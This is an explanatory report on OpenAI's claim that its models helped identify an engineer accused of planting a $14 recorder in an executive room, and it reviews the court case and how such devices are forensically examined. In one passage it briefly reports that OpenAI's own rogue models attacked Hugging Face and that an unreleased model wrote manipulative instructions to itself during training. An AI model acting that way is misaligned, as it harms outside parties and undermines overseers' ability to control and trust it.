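# OpenAI's use of its own AI models to investigate the recording device in its conference room

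## The recording device, the arrest and the court case so far

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On or about 30 September 2026, its security staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room at one of its buildings in the city. FBI agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the US Justice Department announced a charge against him on 13 October. The same day, OpenAI said that it had used its own AI models (systems like those behind ChatGPT, which can analyze text, code and images) to understand the recorder and to identify the employee who planted it. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. His trial, which a federal judge has set for January 2027, will deal mainly with whether he planted the recorder, and less with how much the models helped to find the person who did.

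### The sweep and the arrest

OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden listening devices, found the recorder during a search, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. Such teams search rooms by hand and by eye, including behind fittings and along cables, and with instruments. A spectrum analyser can detect a bug that is transmitting radio signals, but it is much less useful against a recorder that stores sound and sends nothing. To find such a recorder, searchers carry a non-linear junction detector, which emits a radio signal and registers the harmonics that semiconductor parts send back, even when the device containing them is off. The back of a television is itself full of semiconductors, so searchers have to check there by eye. Forlini does not say whether the team found this recorder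 with an instrument or by eye.

The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the room's television, according to the Department of Justice's press release announcing the case, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on or about 28 September, which would mean this first device had been in place for about two days. Prosecutors treat the choice of room as significant because executives often used it to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

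OpenAI reported the find to the FBI but did not dismiss Alfozan until 9 October, the day the FBI arrested him. The company told Fortune that it coordinated the timing of the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation. In the meantime, it placed him on leave, cut off his network access, took back his company equipment and restricted where in the office he could go.

These precautions seem to have had a gap. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October Alfozan went back into the executive conference room and looked behind the television, where the first device had been, and that on or about the same day he left a bag containing a similar recorder, the second device, in another room. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. That may be fair, but her account doesn't date the individual restrictions, and some may have come after 5 October. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal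 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October camera footage as showing Alfozan planting the recorder. But by the Justice Department's dates, the recorder was planted a week earlier, and the footage shows, at most, someone checking on it.

On 13 October a court unsealed the complaint against the engineer, and he made his first appearance before a federal judge. The defence first responded publicly a day later. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the arrest a surprise, and described him as proud to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character,'* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the government's allegations, reports that the defence also asked the public to withhold judgment.

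### The charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or "endeavoring" to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice. The wording follows the federal Wiretap Act, at section 2511(1)(b) of title 18 of the US Code. Under the Act, an oral communication is speech by someone who reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it, which clearly covers a closed meeting of executives. Because the offence includes attempts, prosecutors do not have to prove that the recorder captured a usable conversation or that anyone passed one on. They do have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally.

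The maximum penalty is five years in prison followed by three years of supervised release, and a fine of $250,000. Federal sentences are often well below the maximum.

The case opened with a criminal complaint, an early and fairly weak form of accusation. An investigator swears to a statement of facts, and a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles the first steps of a case, including bail) decides whether those facts show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. The defence takes no part. An indictment carries more formal weight. It comes from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree to it. The Constitution requires an indictment for a serious federal charge unless the defendant waives it, in which case prosecutors file a document called an information. But a grand jury also hears only the prosecution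 and decides only whether there is probable cause. A conviction, by contrast, requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt at a trial.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single count of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal. In federal court, a defendant enters a plea to a felony only on an indictment or an information, so one of these must have replaced the complaint by then. The case has not yet gone to trial.

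### Whether anything leaked

As of 13 October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything leaked, Forlini reported. OpenAI's own public statement was narrower. The company said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has in effect copied the model.) The statement offers some reassurance, because these are the assets an AI company most fears losing, but a microphone behind a television could not have taken them. It could have picked up conversations, which OpenAI's statement did not mention. On those, the public has only the more general report from Forlini, made two weeks after the discovery, while the investigation was still open.

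Officials' public statements went further than the charge. In the Justice Department's release, Kash Patel, the FBI director, placed the case among the bureau's counterintelligence priorities, and Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology". But the complaint does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) pointed out, and prosecutors have not charged theft of trade secrets. Whether Alfozan waited for his trial in jail or at home later depended largely on this gap between what he was charged with and what he was suspected of.

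### Detention in October

Federal law lets a judge jail a defendant before trial only if no release conditions would reasonably ensure that he comes to court and that other people stay safe. Prosecutors argued that Alfozan, a Saudi national, was a flight risk. In a memo of 18 October, they wrote that he had been "mere days" from leaving for Saudi Arabia when the FBI arrested him (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, Associated Press, 2026). He had booked one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their infant son for 12 October. The day after his arrest, his wife and son left on a ticket that, prosecutors said, a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. He had savings from a decade of work in Silicon Valley and at least two Saudi bank accounts. Prosecutors also alleged that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member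 of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, relaying WIRED).

His lawyers answered most of this. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview the next month. They said he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the couple meant to spend his paternity leave, about two months, in Saudi Arabia. They later explained that the military official was an in-law of his wife, who had left over a visa problem and planned to come back. The purchase date is the strongest of these points, because tickets bought in the first half of September cannot have been a reaction to a discovery on the 30th. But it does not show that he meant to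 return, and prosecutors could argue that he had less to fear from getting caught because he had already booked his departure.

The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, seems to have been concerned mainly with who would lose money if Alfozan fled. Alfozan offered about $1 million, nearly everything he owned, as security for a bond, which is a promise to pay the court if the defendant fails to appear. A bond deters defendants from fleeing because they would lose money. But the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had sent a letter offering to cover the bond, whatever its size, and Tse wondered aloud whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he ran. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying at the hearing, "Seems like a blank check." On 19 October, Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear and kept him in jail.

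Prosecutors had not settled on a motive. In the same filing, they wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, and that his conduct was criminal in any of these cases. They warned that the investigation "may result in additional serious charges".

### Release in November

On 17 November, Vince Chhabria, the district judge who will preside at the trial, set it for 20 January 2027 after the defence asked for a speedy trial (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. The defence also wants to use Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to go through the evidence, and prosecutors object.

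Alfozan's lawyer David Rizk had meanwhile asked for his release again. His motion stated that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" to support the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, or the "speculation" that he was working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors replied that the motion made light of a serious charge and "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete". Both sides could be right. The public has only the defence's paraphrase of the admission, and "no new evidence" does not rule out evidence the government already had in October. But six weeks after the arrest, the government had not brought the further charges it had warned of.

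Tse ruled for the defence on 24 November. He said the government's case, which was limited to intercepting conversations, did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), an AFP report that draws on The New York Times. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. He set the bond at $1 million. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. Their guarantee partly answers the October worry about a blank cheque, since they would lose money if he fled, though a government willing to repay him could presumably repay them too. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor, stay in Northern California and wait for trial at home. The judge saw no imminent risk of flight, according to CNBC's report as carried in 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*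 (2026).

Prosecutors presented evidence that Alfozan had ties to the Saudi government, including the consulate's letter, and the defence mostly disputed what those ties meant. Prosecutors lacked evidence that he had been spying for anyone. Some coverage overstated the ruling. The Jerusalem Post, for example, wrote that the prosecution had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. Tse also did not decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder, which is a matter for the trial.

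Prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release the next day, 25 November, arguing that Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia gave him the same reason to leave as when Tse first detained him. This argument has some force, because the ties that troubled the judge in October remained in late November, although the theory linking them to the recorder had weakened. The disagreement is over how much a weaker espionage case should affect the judgment of whether he will appear for trial. It plausibly should count for something, since a defendant who faces at most five years has less reason to flee than one who faces an espionage charge. Alfozan's lawyer answered that his client was complying with every condition of his release and was not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

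As of 3 December 2026, Alfozan was free on the bond, and the government's motion to return him to jail was due before a federal judge at 1 p.m. that day.

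## What OpenAI said its models did

OpenAI's newsroom account announced the discovery of the recorder in a short post on X on 13 October, which Sadler (2026) reproduced in full in *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. One sentence described the company's use of AI. It said "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from" and gave the result as "identifying that a specific employee had planted it a few days earlier". A spokesperson used identical words to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News ran as *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

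In the rest of the post, OpenAI thanked the FBI agents and prosecutors, said it had dismissed the employee, and gave its assurance about weights, source code and customer data. It ended by calling the case "an example of how AI can help address these sophisticated security threats".

### The wording

OpenAI wrote "models", which Sadler paraphrased more narrowly as the company's "AI chatbot". AI companies often say "our models" for anything in their range, so OpenAI's wording could be accurate even if investigators used only one model.

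It is harder to tell from the post who identified the employee. OpenAI wrote that "we" used its models and in doing so identified the employee. It did not write that a model had produced a name, but it also did not mention any other source, such as human investigators, cameras or staff records. A reader with only the post would probably conclude that the models did most of the identifying. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) says the models were used "to help identify" the employee, while The Next Web's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) says OpenAI used them to understand the device and identify who planted it. The post's wording allows either reading, but TechSpot's is safer because it fits better with what OpenAI told reporters the same day.

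The post also treats as settled that the employee planted the recorder. Prosecutors still have to prove that to a jury.

### What OpenAI told reporters

The most detailed account of the models' role is a short passage in Gizmodo's *Here's How OpenAI Says It Used AI to Find a Spy* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told Pearl that its investigators had given the models forensic images of the recorder's storage, along with images of what Pearl calls "some kind of data changes". A forensic image is an exact copy of everything on a storage device, including areas that look empty, which lets investigators work without altering the original. The models' results, combined with the investigators' own analysis, led the company to a suspect.

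Pearl's claim is more modest and more believable than the one in the post. By Pearl's account, people chose the material, ran it through the models and did their own analysis, and this combined work led to the suspect. But the account does not make clear how much the people and the models each contributed. A model may have found the decisive clue, or it may have tidied up notes on a clue that somebody had already found.

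The phrase about data changes is too vague to interpret with confidence. Investigators might have compared copies of the storage made at different times, or looked at records of when files changed. Either could help show when the recorder began working.

Encryption limits what the models could have learned from the forensic images. OpenAI's security team tried to export the data from the recorder's memory card but could not examine it because it was encrypted, according to TechSpot. The Next Web reported that, as of 14 October, nothing in the public material showed whether anyone had since read the contents. Language models have no special ability to break sound encryption. If the whole card was encrypted, a copy would look like random numbers to a model, though it might still show how much of the card had been written to. If only the recordings were encrypted, file names, sizes and dates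 could have remained readable. The recorder's firmware (the program that made it work) may also have been stored in separate, readable memory. OpenAI has not said which of these was the case, so it is unclear how much the models could read.

The company's other remarks were mostly about the recorder and the employee. It told both Pearl and Forlini that the device was encrypted, built to avoid detection, and able to transfer data as well as record sound. It also told Pearl that there was evidence the employee planned to install more bugs, but did not say whether a model had found that evidence.

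When a reporter in Dublin asked OpenAI's finance chief about the case on 14 October, she thanked the security team and declined to give details. The company appears to have given no fuller account by early December, whether in an interview, a blog post or a court filing.

### The claims taken separately

OpenAI's sentence contains up to three claims: its models helped it understand the device, they helped it find out where the device had come from, and this led to a particular employee. Some of these would require much more of a model than others.

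OpenAI's claim about understanding the device is the easiest to accept, partly because "understand" covers so much. It could mean recognising the circuit board from a photograph, or it could mean working through the firmware to establish what the recorder captured, how it encrypted the sound and where it would have sent it, which would take a skilled person much longer. OpenAI has described what it learned about the device but has not said which parts came from a model or, most importantly, whether investigators gave a model the firmware. At least one part did not need AI, because, as Forlini noted, the manufacturer's brand is visible on the recorder in the photograph that the FBI released.

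"Where it had come from" is ambiguous. It may refer to the maker or seller of the hardware, in which case a model might have helped investigators find a product page or a purchase, though OpenAI has disclosed no seller, order or purchase date. It may also mean who brought the recorder into the building. The words that follow, about a specific employee, suggest this second meaning. If that is right, the sentence contains two claims rather than three.

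The most important claim is the identification of the employee, which OpenAI has not fully explained. A recorder's storage does not normally contain the name of the person who hid it, so identifying that person requires matching something on the device with records about people, such as network connections, door-badge entries, camera footage or purchases. OpenAI has told reporters about the forensic images of the device but nothing about the records used for comparison. It has not said whether the models saw any staff records, or whether a model or a person made the match.

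OpenAI also has not said what the models returned. A single name with supporting reasons would be more impressive than a list of forty employees who had been near the room, which would be useful but ordinary and would have left people to do the rest of the investigation. The number of people flagged also matters for fairness. If a company used a model to search the records of 5,000 employees, and it wrongly flagged only one in a hundred of the innocent ones, it would produce about fifty innocent suspects and at most one guilty one. Nobody outside the company can judge how well the method worked without knowing how many wrong names came up and how investigators ruled them out.

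OpenAI also said the recorder was placed in the room "a few days earlier", on about 28 September, but has not said how it arrived at that date. According to ABC News, the room had no camera at the time, so the date must have come from another source, perhaps the device itself, cameras elsewhere in the office, or the date of the previous sweep. Analysis of the storage could have helped here, since knowing when a recorder started writing data narrows down who could have planted it.

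OpenAI has also not said how long the models' work took. The countermeasures team found the recorder on 30 September, and by 8 October prosecutors were asking a court to seal the case against Alfozan, The Next Web reported. The whole investigation, including the models' work, therefore took at most about eight days to reach a named suspect, and possibly much less.

How much the models contributed during those eight days depends on whether they pointed to Alfozan before or after about 5 October, when he allegedly returned to the room and left the bag, which also held his wallet and identification. Before then, they would have given investigators a lead when there was no evidence as obvious as the wallet, whereas afterwards they would have confirmed what the wallet had already made fairly plain. OpenAI's post put the identification before the referral to the FBI, and Forlini reported that the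 company contacted the bureau after finding the device. That hints at an early identification, but a short public statement may not list events in order, and neither account dates the referral.

OpenAI told Pearl that it removed Alfozan's access step by step as the investigation deepened. That could mean its suspicion grew slowly, or equally that it was sure early on and did not want to alert him.

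For all of these claims, OpenAI has not named the model or models involved, or said whether they were internal systems or ones customers can use. It has not published the instructions investigators gave, any mistakes the models made, or the checks people carried out before acting on the results.

### Reasons for saying so little

OpenAI has good reasons to say little publicly. The company described the criminal investigation as ongoing, and its investigators may have to testify. The defence could then use any loose public description of their work to challenge them. Publishing which logs the company keeps and how it searches them would also help the next employee who wanted to plant a recorder. On this view, a lawyer would have advised the finance chief's refusal in Dublin.

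This explains the secrecy about network logs and staff records. But it is harder to see how naming the model, or saying whether a model or a person first connected Alfozan with the device, could have harmed the investigation once he was in custody. OpenAI might have wanted to keep an unreleased model secret, but that would be a commercial reason. The company was not obliged to mention its models, but it chose to publicise their part in the investigation while withholding the information needed to assess it.

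OpenAI also sells these models, and the story is good for business. Forlini wrote that the company was using the event to showcase how its technology can help against such threats, and the last line of the post reads very much that way. There was a precedent in July, when OpenAI published a blog post about an attack by its own rogue models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the post ended with a pitch for OpenAI's products and for a programme that gives selected companies access to its models for cyber defence. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the attack to show off its models. Fortune found no evidence of that, and noted reports that the company's own safety teams had been alarmed.

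In the recorder case, too, OpenAI's commercial motive is a reason to suspect that it exaggerated what its models did, but a poor reason to suspect that it made the story up. Its staff use AI models all day and would almost certainly have tried them on a strange device found in their own conference room. How much the models helped is doubtful. The claim also gave OpenAI something flattering to say that day about an embarrassing event, the alleged bugging of its executives by one of its own engineers.

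OpenAI has been willing to publish unflattering technical details before it has the full picture. In September it introduced a framework for publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models soon after noticing it, even before it had fully explained or fixed the problem (Pearl, 2026, *Be Transparent Only If Asked*). The first six reports included specifics, such as the 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written manipulative instructions to itself during training. The comparison with the recording device investigation is not quite fair, because the framework covers misbehaving models and, as far as is known, none of those reports touched on a pending prosecution.

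What OpenAI publishes after the January trial should help show which explanation is closer to the truth. If it has kept quiet because of the investigation, it will have much less reason to do so once the case is over. It would probably then publish a technical account that names the model, describes the material it received, and says how long it took and where it went wrong. If the claim was mainly publicity, OpenAI will more likely repeat it in talks and sales material without adding detail. A polished case study would fit both explanations, so unflattering details would be more informative, especially how much the investigators already knew when they turned to the models.

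Some of this may come out sooner through the court case. Under federal rules, the defence can ask for documents that the government holds and that are material to preparing its case, which could include the models' output if OpenAI gave it to the FBI. The defence would need a subpoena for anything the company kept. Such material usually stays out of public view unless the two sides fight over it. If the models never come up at trial, that would be only weak evidence against OpenAI's claim. A prosecutor with camera footage has little reason to explain a language model to a jury, and investigators often use a lead to find better evidence and then present only that evidence.

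## What the device was and how such a device is analysed

The first device was a development board, a small circuit board that hobbyists and engineers use to build their own electronics. The FBI identified it in its criminal complaint as the Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*, which found the board for $14 on the maker's website and $24 on Amazon.

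Whatever else OpenAI's models did to "understand the device", identifying it was easy, since outsiders did so without needing the complaint. Nzyme (2026), which makes software that monitors wireless networks, matched the board to the Justice Department's photograph on the day of the announcement, after "a little bit of research", and gave the maker's exact price as $13.99. *The 'Sophisticated' Bug OpenAI Found in Its Conference Room Can Be Yours* (Pearl, 2026) made the same match that evening.

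### The board

The board measures 21 by 17.8 millimetres. Its main chip, the ESP32-S3, combines a small processor with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios. The "Sense" version adds a digital microphone, a slot for a microSD memory card and a detachable camera sensor. A reseller's product page, ameriDroid's *XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense*, lists 8 megabytes of flash, the permanent memory that holds the firmware, and 8 megabytes of working memory, which is erased when the power goes off.

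People mostly use the board for learning and for gadgets, and recording speech to a memory card is a fairly ordinary use of it. In *Keyword Spotting (KWS)*, an exercise from an online textbook, students program the board to recognise spoken words. *Miniature ChatGPT Voice Assistant based on XIAO ESP32S3*, a set of hobby project instructions from the board's maker, Seeed Studio, calls for a memory card of up to 32 gigabytes to hold the recordings.

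Accounts differ on whether the device recorded video. It had a microphone and could connect to a camera, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters report that draws on the complaint. That leaves open whether a camera was attached. Pearl wrote that the device filmed the back of the television the whole time, and on 5 October caught Alfozan looking at it. The second claim cannot be right, because ABC News reported that the 5 October footage came from a camera OpenAI had added to the room after the discovery, and by Forlini's account the recorder was no longer there. The Justice Department calls the device an audio recorder, and the charge covers only oral communications.

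In a filing that the press reported on 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's personal computer held "hundreds of audio files", including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many of them about possible trade secrets. *The Guy Accused of Bugging OpenAI Allegedly Captured Possible Trade Secrets* (Pearl, 2026) relays this from Bloomberg. It also cites The New York Times, which reported that, according to prosecutors, the bug had recorded talks with OpenAI customers and privileged legal discussions. These allegations are much more serious than anything public in October, when neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

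By OpenAI's estimate, the first device was behind the television for about two days at the end of September, so it cannot have recorded meetings from there in the first three weeks of the month. Another recorder, an earlier placement that nobody noticed or an ordinary phone could have recorded them. The dates therefore fit poorly with Pearl's reading of the filing, which is that the $14 device worked very well. If the allegation is true, someone was recording conversations at OpenAI for weeks, but that is little evidence of how well this particular board performed.

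### Whether it was "sophisticated"

OpenAI called the board a "sophisticated recording device". It told Forlini that the recorder had advanced encryption, audio monitoring and a data transfer method designed to evade monitoring. Pearl mocked the word "sophisticated" because of the board's price, but partly conceded that it fit, because the builder had apparently used the board's Wi-Fi to send data to another device.

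The $14 price shows that the recorder's parts were ordinary, but it is very weak evidence about the firmware. The same board can run a few lines from a tutorial or a long, carefully written program, and it would look the same in a photograph either way. OpenAI's description is mostly about what the recorder did, which depends on the program, so it does not really conflict with the price.

The best public evidence about the program is indirect. In a release that Nzyme quotes, the US attorney's office alleges that someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about building such a recorder. The prompts, from 24 to 30 September, covered continuous recording, Wi-Fi, live listening, remote access and encrypting the card. These features closely match OpenAI's description of the device, though the prompts may not have been about it. Even if they were, the builder may not have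 got every feature to work. A chatbot may also have written much of the code, in which case the recorder could have been more sophisticated than its builder could have made alone.

The ESP32-S3 has built-in encryption circuits, so encrypting data with it is easier than it sounds. A standard cipher is just as strong when a beginner switches it on, provided they handle the key properly. The fact that OpenAI's security team had trouble getting into the card is therefore only weak evidence that an expert was involved.

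The claim about evading monitoring is harder to judge. Nzyme lists four ways to get recordings off a board like this: over Bluetooth, through the board's own Wi-Fi network, through another Wi-Fi network, or by coming back for the card. The first three produce radio signals that a company can look for, and Nzyme believes its software would have detected this device very early. Nzyme has a product to promote and admits that it is speculating about the recorder. Still, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are among the easier signals to monitor, so whether OpenAI's description is accurate depends a good deal on which method the builder chose, and OpenAI has not disclosed the method.

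A copy of the firmware would settle most of the dispute. An independent examiner could see how much of it came from published examples, how it protected the encryption key and what made the radio transmit. If the program was tutorial code with the encryption switched on, "sophisticated" would be an overstatement. OpenAI's wireless logs for 28 to 30 September might show whether the recorder transmitted at all. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own description. OpenAI would look less careless if an expert had bugged it, while Alfozan's lawyers have called him an "overly curious tinkerer", according to Pearl, who cites the Financial Times.

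### How investigators examine an unknown device

OpenAI has not described its method. The steps below are a reconstruction from general forensic practice, and the company's investigators may have skipped some or worked in a different order.

Before examiners touch the electronics, they photograph the device in place and decide whether to unplug it, since unplugging it erases the working memory, which may hold an encryption key. They also keep the toilet paper it was wrapped in, because fingerprints or DNA on the paper could identify a person more directly than anything in the code. Finding those traces requires a laboratory, and a language model can contribute almost nothing to that work.

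Next they identify the parts. Makers print names and part numbers on boards and chips, and most of these can be looked up in public documents that describe the memory, radios and connectors. A model can read the markings from a photograph, find the documents and list the places where data might be stored within minutes. With the brand in plain view, a person could do it nearly as fast. A person also has to examine the board under magnification for changes to the standard design, such as an extra part or a rewired connection. The textbook exercise lists a 1600 × 1200 camera sensor for this board, while ameriDroid lists a higher-resolution one, so if the recorder had a camera, the sensor version might hint at when someone bought the device.

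The examiner then copies the memory. This board can keep data without power in two places, the removable card and the flash. To copy the card, the examiner connects it through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the card but not change it. The examiner then calculates a hash, a short number derived from all the data. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and if the numbers match, the copy has not changed.

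Examiners can often read the flash memory through the USB connection that programmers use to load firmware. If the builder has locked that connection, a laboratory may have to unsolder the memory chip. A person should do this work, because a wrong command can erase the original data and a witness may have to explain the procedure in court. A model can draft the procedure and check the records afterwards.

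OpenAI told Pearl that its models had analysed forensic images of the stored data, so someone had evidently copied the data before the models started. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, writes instead that the encryption led OpenAI to focus on the hardware. Cross gives no source for this, and OpenAI's own account is more reliable.

A model could probably save the most time by reading the firmware. The flash contains machine code, which people can hardly read. An examiner first extracts any ordinary text, such as error messages, file names and network names. A program called a decompiler then converts the machine code into something like source code, but without most of the names and comments that made the original easy to follow. Much of the result is usually the chip maker's standard software, which appears in many other products, and the code written for this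 recorder may be only a small part of it.

A model can set aside the standard software, suggest what each remaining piece does, and explain in plain language when the recorder starts, what it saves and when it transmits. An experienced analyst can do the same more slowly. The model's explanation needs checking, because a wrong account of decompiled code can be as fluent as a right one. Because the board is cheap, investigators can buy an identical one, load the copied firmware and measure what it does, unless the builder has tied the firmware to the original chip.

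The flash may also contain settings, and boards with this chip usually store the name and password of the last Wi-Fi network they joined. Firmware built with the chip maker's tools normally includes the project's name and the date and time of the build. A model can find these details quickly in a large amount of data, but ordinary forensic software can find many of them too.

Dates on the recordings are less reliable. Without a battery, the board's clock resets to a default date whenever it loses power. Unless the board then gets the correct time from a network, a file from September 2026 might carry a date decades earlier. A model can line up the recorder's dates with other logs and propose a timeline. A person then has to test that timeline against an event whose time is known, such as when staff unplugged the device.

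The amount of data on a recorder's card can help an investigator work out on paper when a recording began, even if nobody can read the data. Speech recorders often take 16,000 samples a second at two bytes each, which is about 115 megabytes an hour without compression, or 5.5 gigabytes in 48 hours. If an examiner found that much new data on the card on 30 September, the recording would have begun around 28 September, the date OpenAI gave. These figures are illustrative because the recorder's settings and the amount of data on the card are not public. The method fails if the recorder paused during silences or wrote over old files.

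### What encryption blocks

How much of this work was possible depends on what the builder encrypted. If only the card was encrypted, examiners might have found the key in the firmware, because a recorder needs a key to encrypt the sound it records. But some kinds of encryption use one key to encrypt data and a different key to decrypt it, and the second key can be kept off the device. The chip can also store a key where its circuits can use it but software cannot read it, and it can encrypt the firmware, which would make a copy of the flash as unreadable as the card.

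Laboratories can sometimes defeat this kind of protection and extract a secret from a chip by disturbing its power supply at the right instant or measuring its electrical activity while it works. This takes special equipment, patience and some luck, and it can destroy the chip. Somebody has to take the measurements, though a model could help interpret them.

Neither people nor models can realistically guess the key. The standard cipher, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A model is more useful for finding mistakes in how a builder used the cipher, such as leaving the key in the code or deriving it from a predictable number. The second device, which The Jerusalem Post describes as similar and customised, may have helped, because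 a builder could have used the same key in both or protected one less well.

Investigators learned some identifying details of the first device despite the encryption. According to the release that Nzyme quotes, prompts from the same chatbot account on 27 and 28 September concerned the recorder's "custom header and unique MAC address". Somebody must have known both details to recognise them in the prompts.

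A MAC address is a number that identifies a device on a network. The ESP32-S3 comes with one from the factory, and an examiner can often read it from the chip even when the memory is encrypted. The word "header" is ambiguous. It can mean a block of data at the start of a file or message, which may stay readable when the rest is encrypted, or a row of connecting pins on a circuit board, which anyone can see. If prosecutors meant the block of data, investigators had got some way into the recorder's data or code, but if they meant the pins, somebody may only have looked at the board.

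Prosecutors seem to have obtained the recordings in the November filing without decrypting the card. The recordings were on a personal computer, and Pearl's account of the filing does not mention any decryption. Investigators often get past encryption by finding an unprotected copy somewhere else.

### Traces that could lead to a person

An examiner learns mostly about the recorder itself. Its audio settings, encryption and transmission timing show what the builder wanted and perhaps how skilled the builder was, but they would be the same whoever hid the device. The traces that investigators could match with records about people vary a good deal in usefulness, and OpenAI had only some of those records.

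The purchase is a weak lead for a company working alone. Seeed Studio and Amazon may know who bought these boards, but retailers do not usually give customer records to other private companies, though the FBI can demand them. OpenAI could have checked its own purchases and perhaps the parcels that arrived at its offices. Even a complete list of buyers might not have identified the person responsible, since several engineers at a company like OpenAI could easily own the same board for innocent reasons.

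Network identifiers are more promising. If the recorder had joined OpenAI's Wi-Fi, the logs could show its MAC address, when it first connected and roughly where. If somebody had tested it earlier at a desk, the logs might show the same address near that desk. A work laptop that had connected directly to the recorder might also have kept a record. But Nzyme notes that a device's address can change, so finding no match would not rule anyone out. Investigators would need only a text search to find an exact match. A model would be more useful if they had to combine incomplete network logs with door records, calendars and camera times.

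Configuration data can come closest to naming a person. The recorder might have stored the name of somebody's home network or phone hotspot. Firmware also sometimes contains the location of a file on the programmer's computer, which can include a username. OpenAI could have checked either against its staff records in a few minutes, with or without AI.

A more impressive possibility is that a model compared the firmware with code that employees had written at work and recognised someone's coding style. OpenAI has given no sign that it tried this, and the result would have been unreliable. Converting source code into machine code removes much of a programmer's style, and if a chatbot had written the program, any remaining style would have been the chatbot's.

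Even if investigators matched the recorder to its owner with certainty, that would not show who put it behind the television, because one person can build a device and another can hide it. To find out who placed it, investigators need evidence about the room, such as camera footage, door records or a witness.

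## What the court papers say tied Alfozan to the device

Most of the evidence about the room came from OpenAI's own cameras. An FBI agent described the footage in an affidavit, the sworn statement that supports the criminal complaint. The affidavit also describes a bag that OpenAI's security staff had searched and questions that someone had typed into two AI tools. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) is the fullest press account of the affidavit.

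The coverage doesn't make clear whether the complaint mentions OpenAI's models. Forlini attributes the claim about the models to the company, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) says the BBC did too. Leaving the models out of the complaint would prove little, since an affidavit only has to establish probable cause and the agent need not describe every lead.

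### The days before the discovery

OpenAI's estimate that someone installed the first device on about 28 September probably comes from the firmware. According to Gioino, someone compiled it, or turned it into machine code, that day. Staff found the recorder on the 30th, so it could have been running this version for about two days at most.

The compile date leaves some doubt about when the recorder was installed. It comes from the clock of the computer that compiled the program, which could have been wrong. Boards of this kind can also accept new firmware over Wi-Fi, so the recorder could already have been behind the television when its builder updated it. An earlier installation would help explain the recordings from throughout September that prosecutors say were on Alfozan's computer.

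The compile date is also the best public clue to what OpenAI's models could have read. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, but the agent wrote that nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files on it, so a model could have learned little from it. (The agent said only that the contents "may have been" encrypted, which is more cautious than OpenAI's explanation.) If investigators had the compile date, though, they had probably read at least part of the firmware, and either a model or an ordinary text search could have helped with that. The date doesn't identify anyone, but investigators can use it to choose which days of camera footage to watch.

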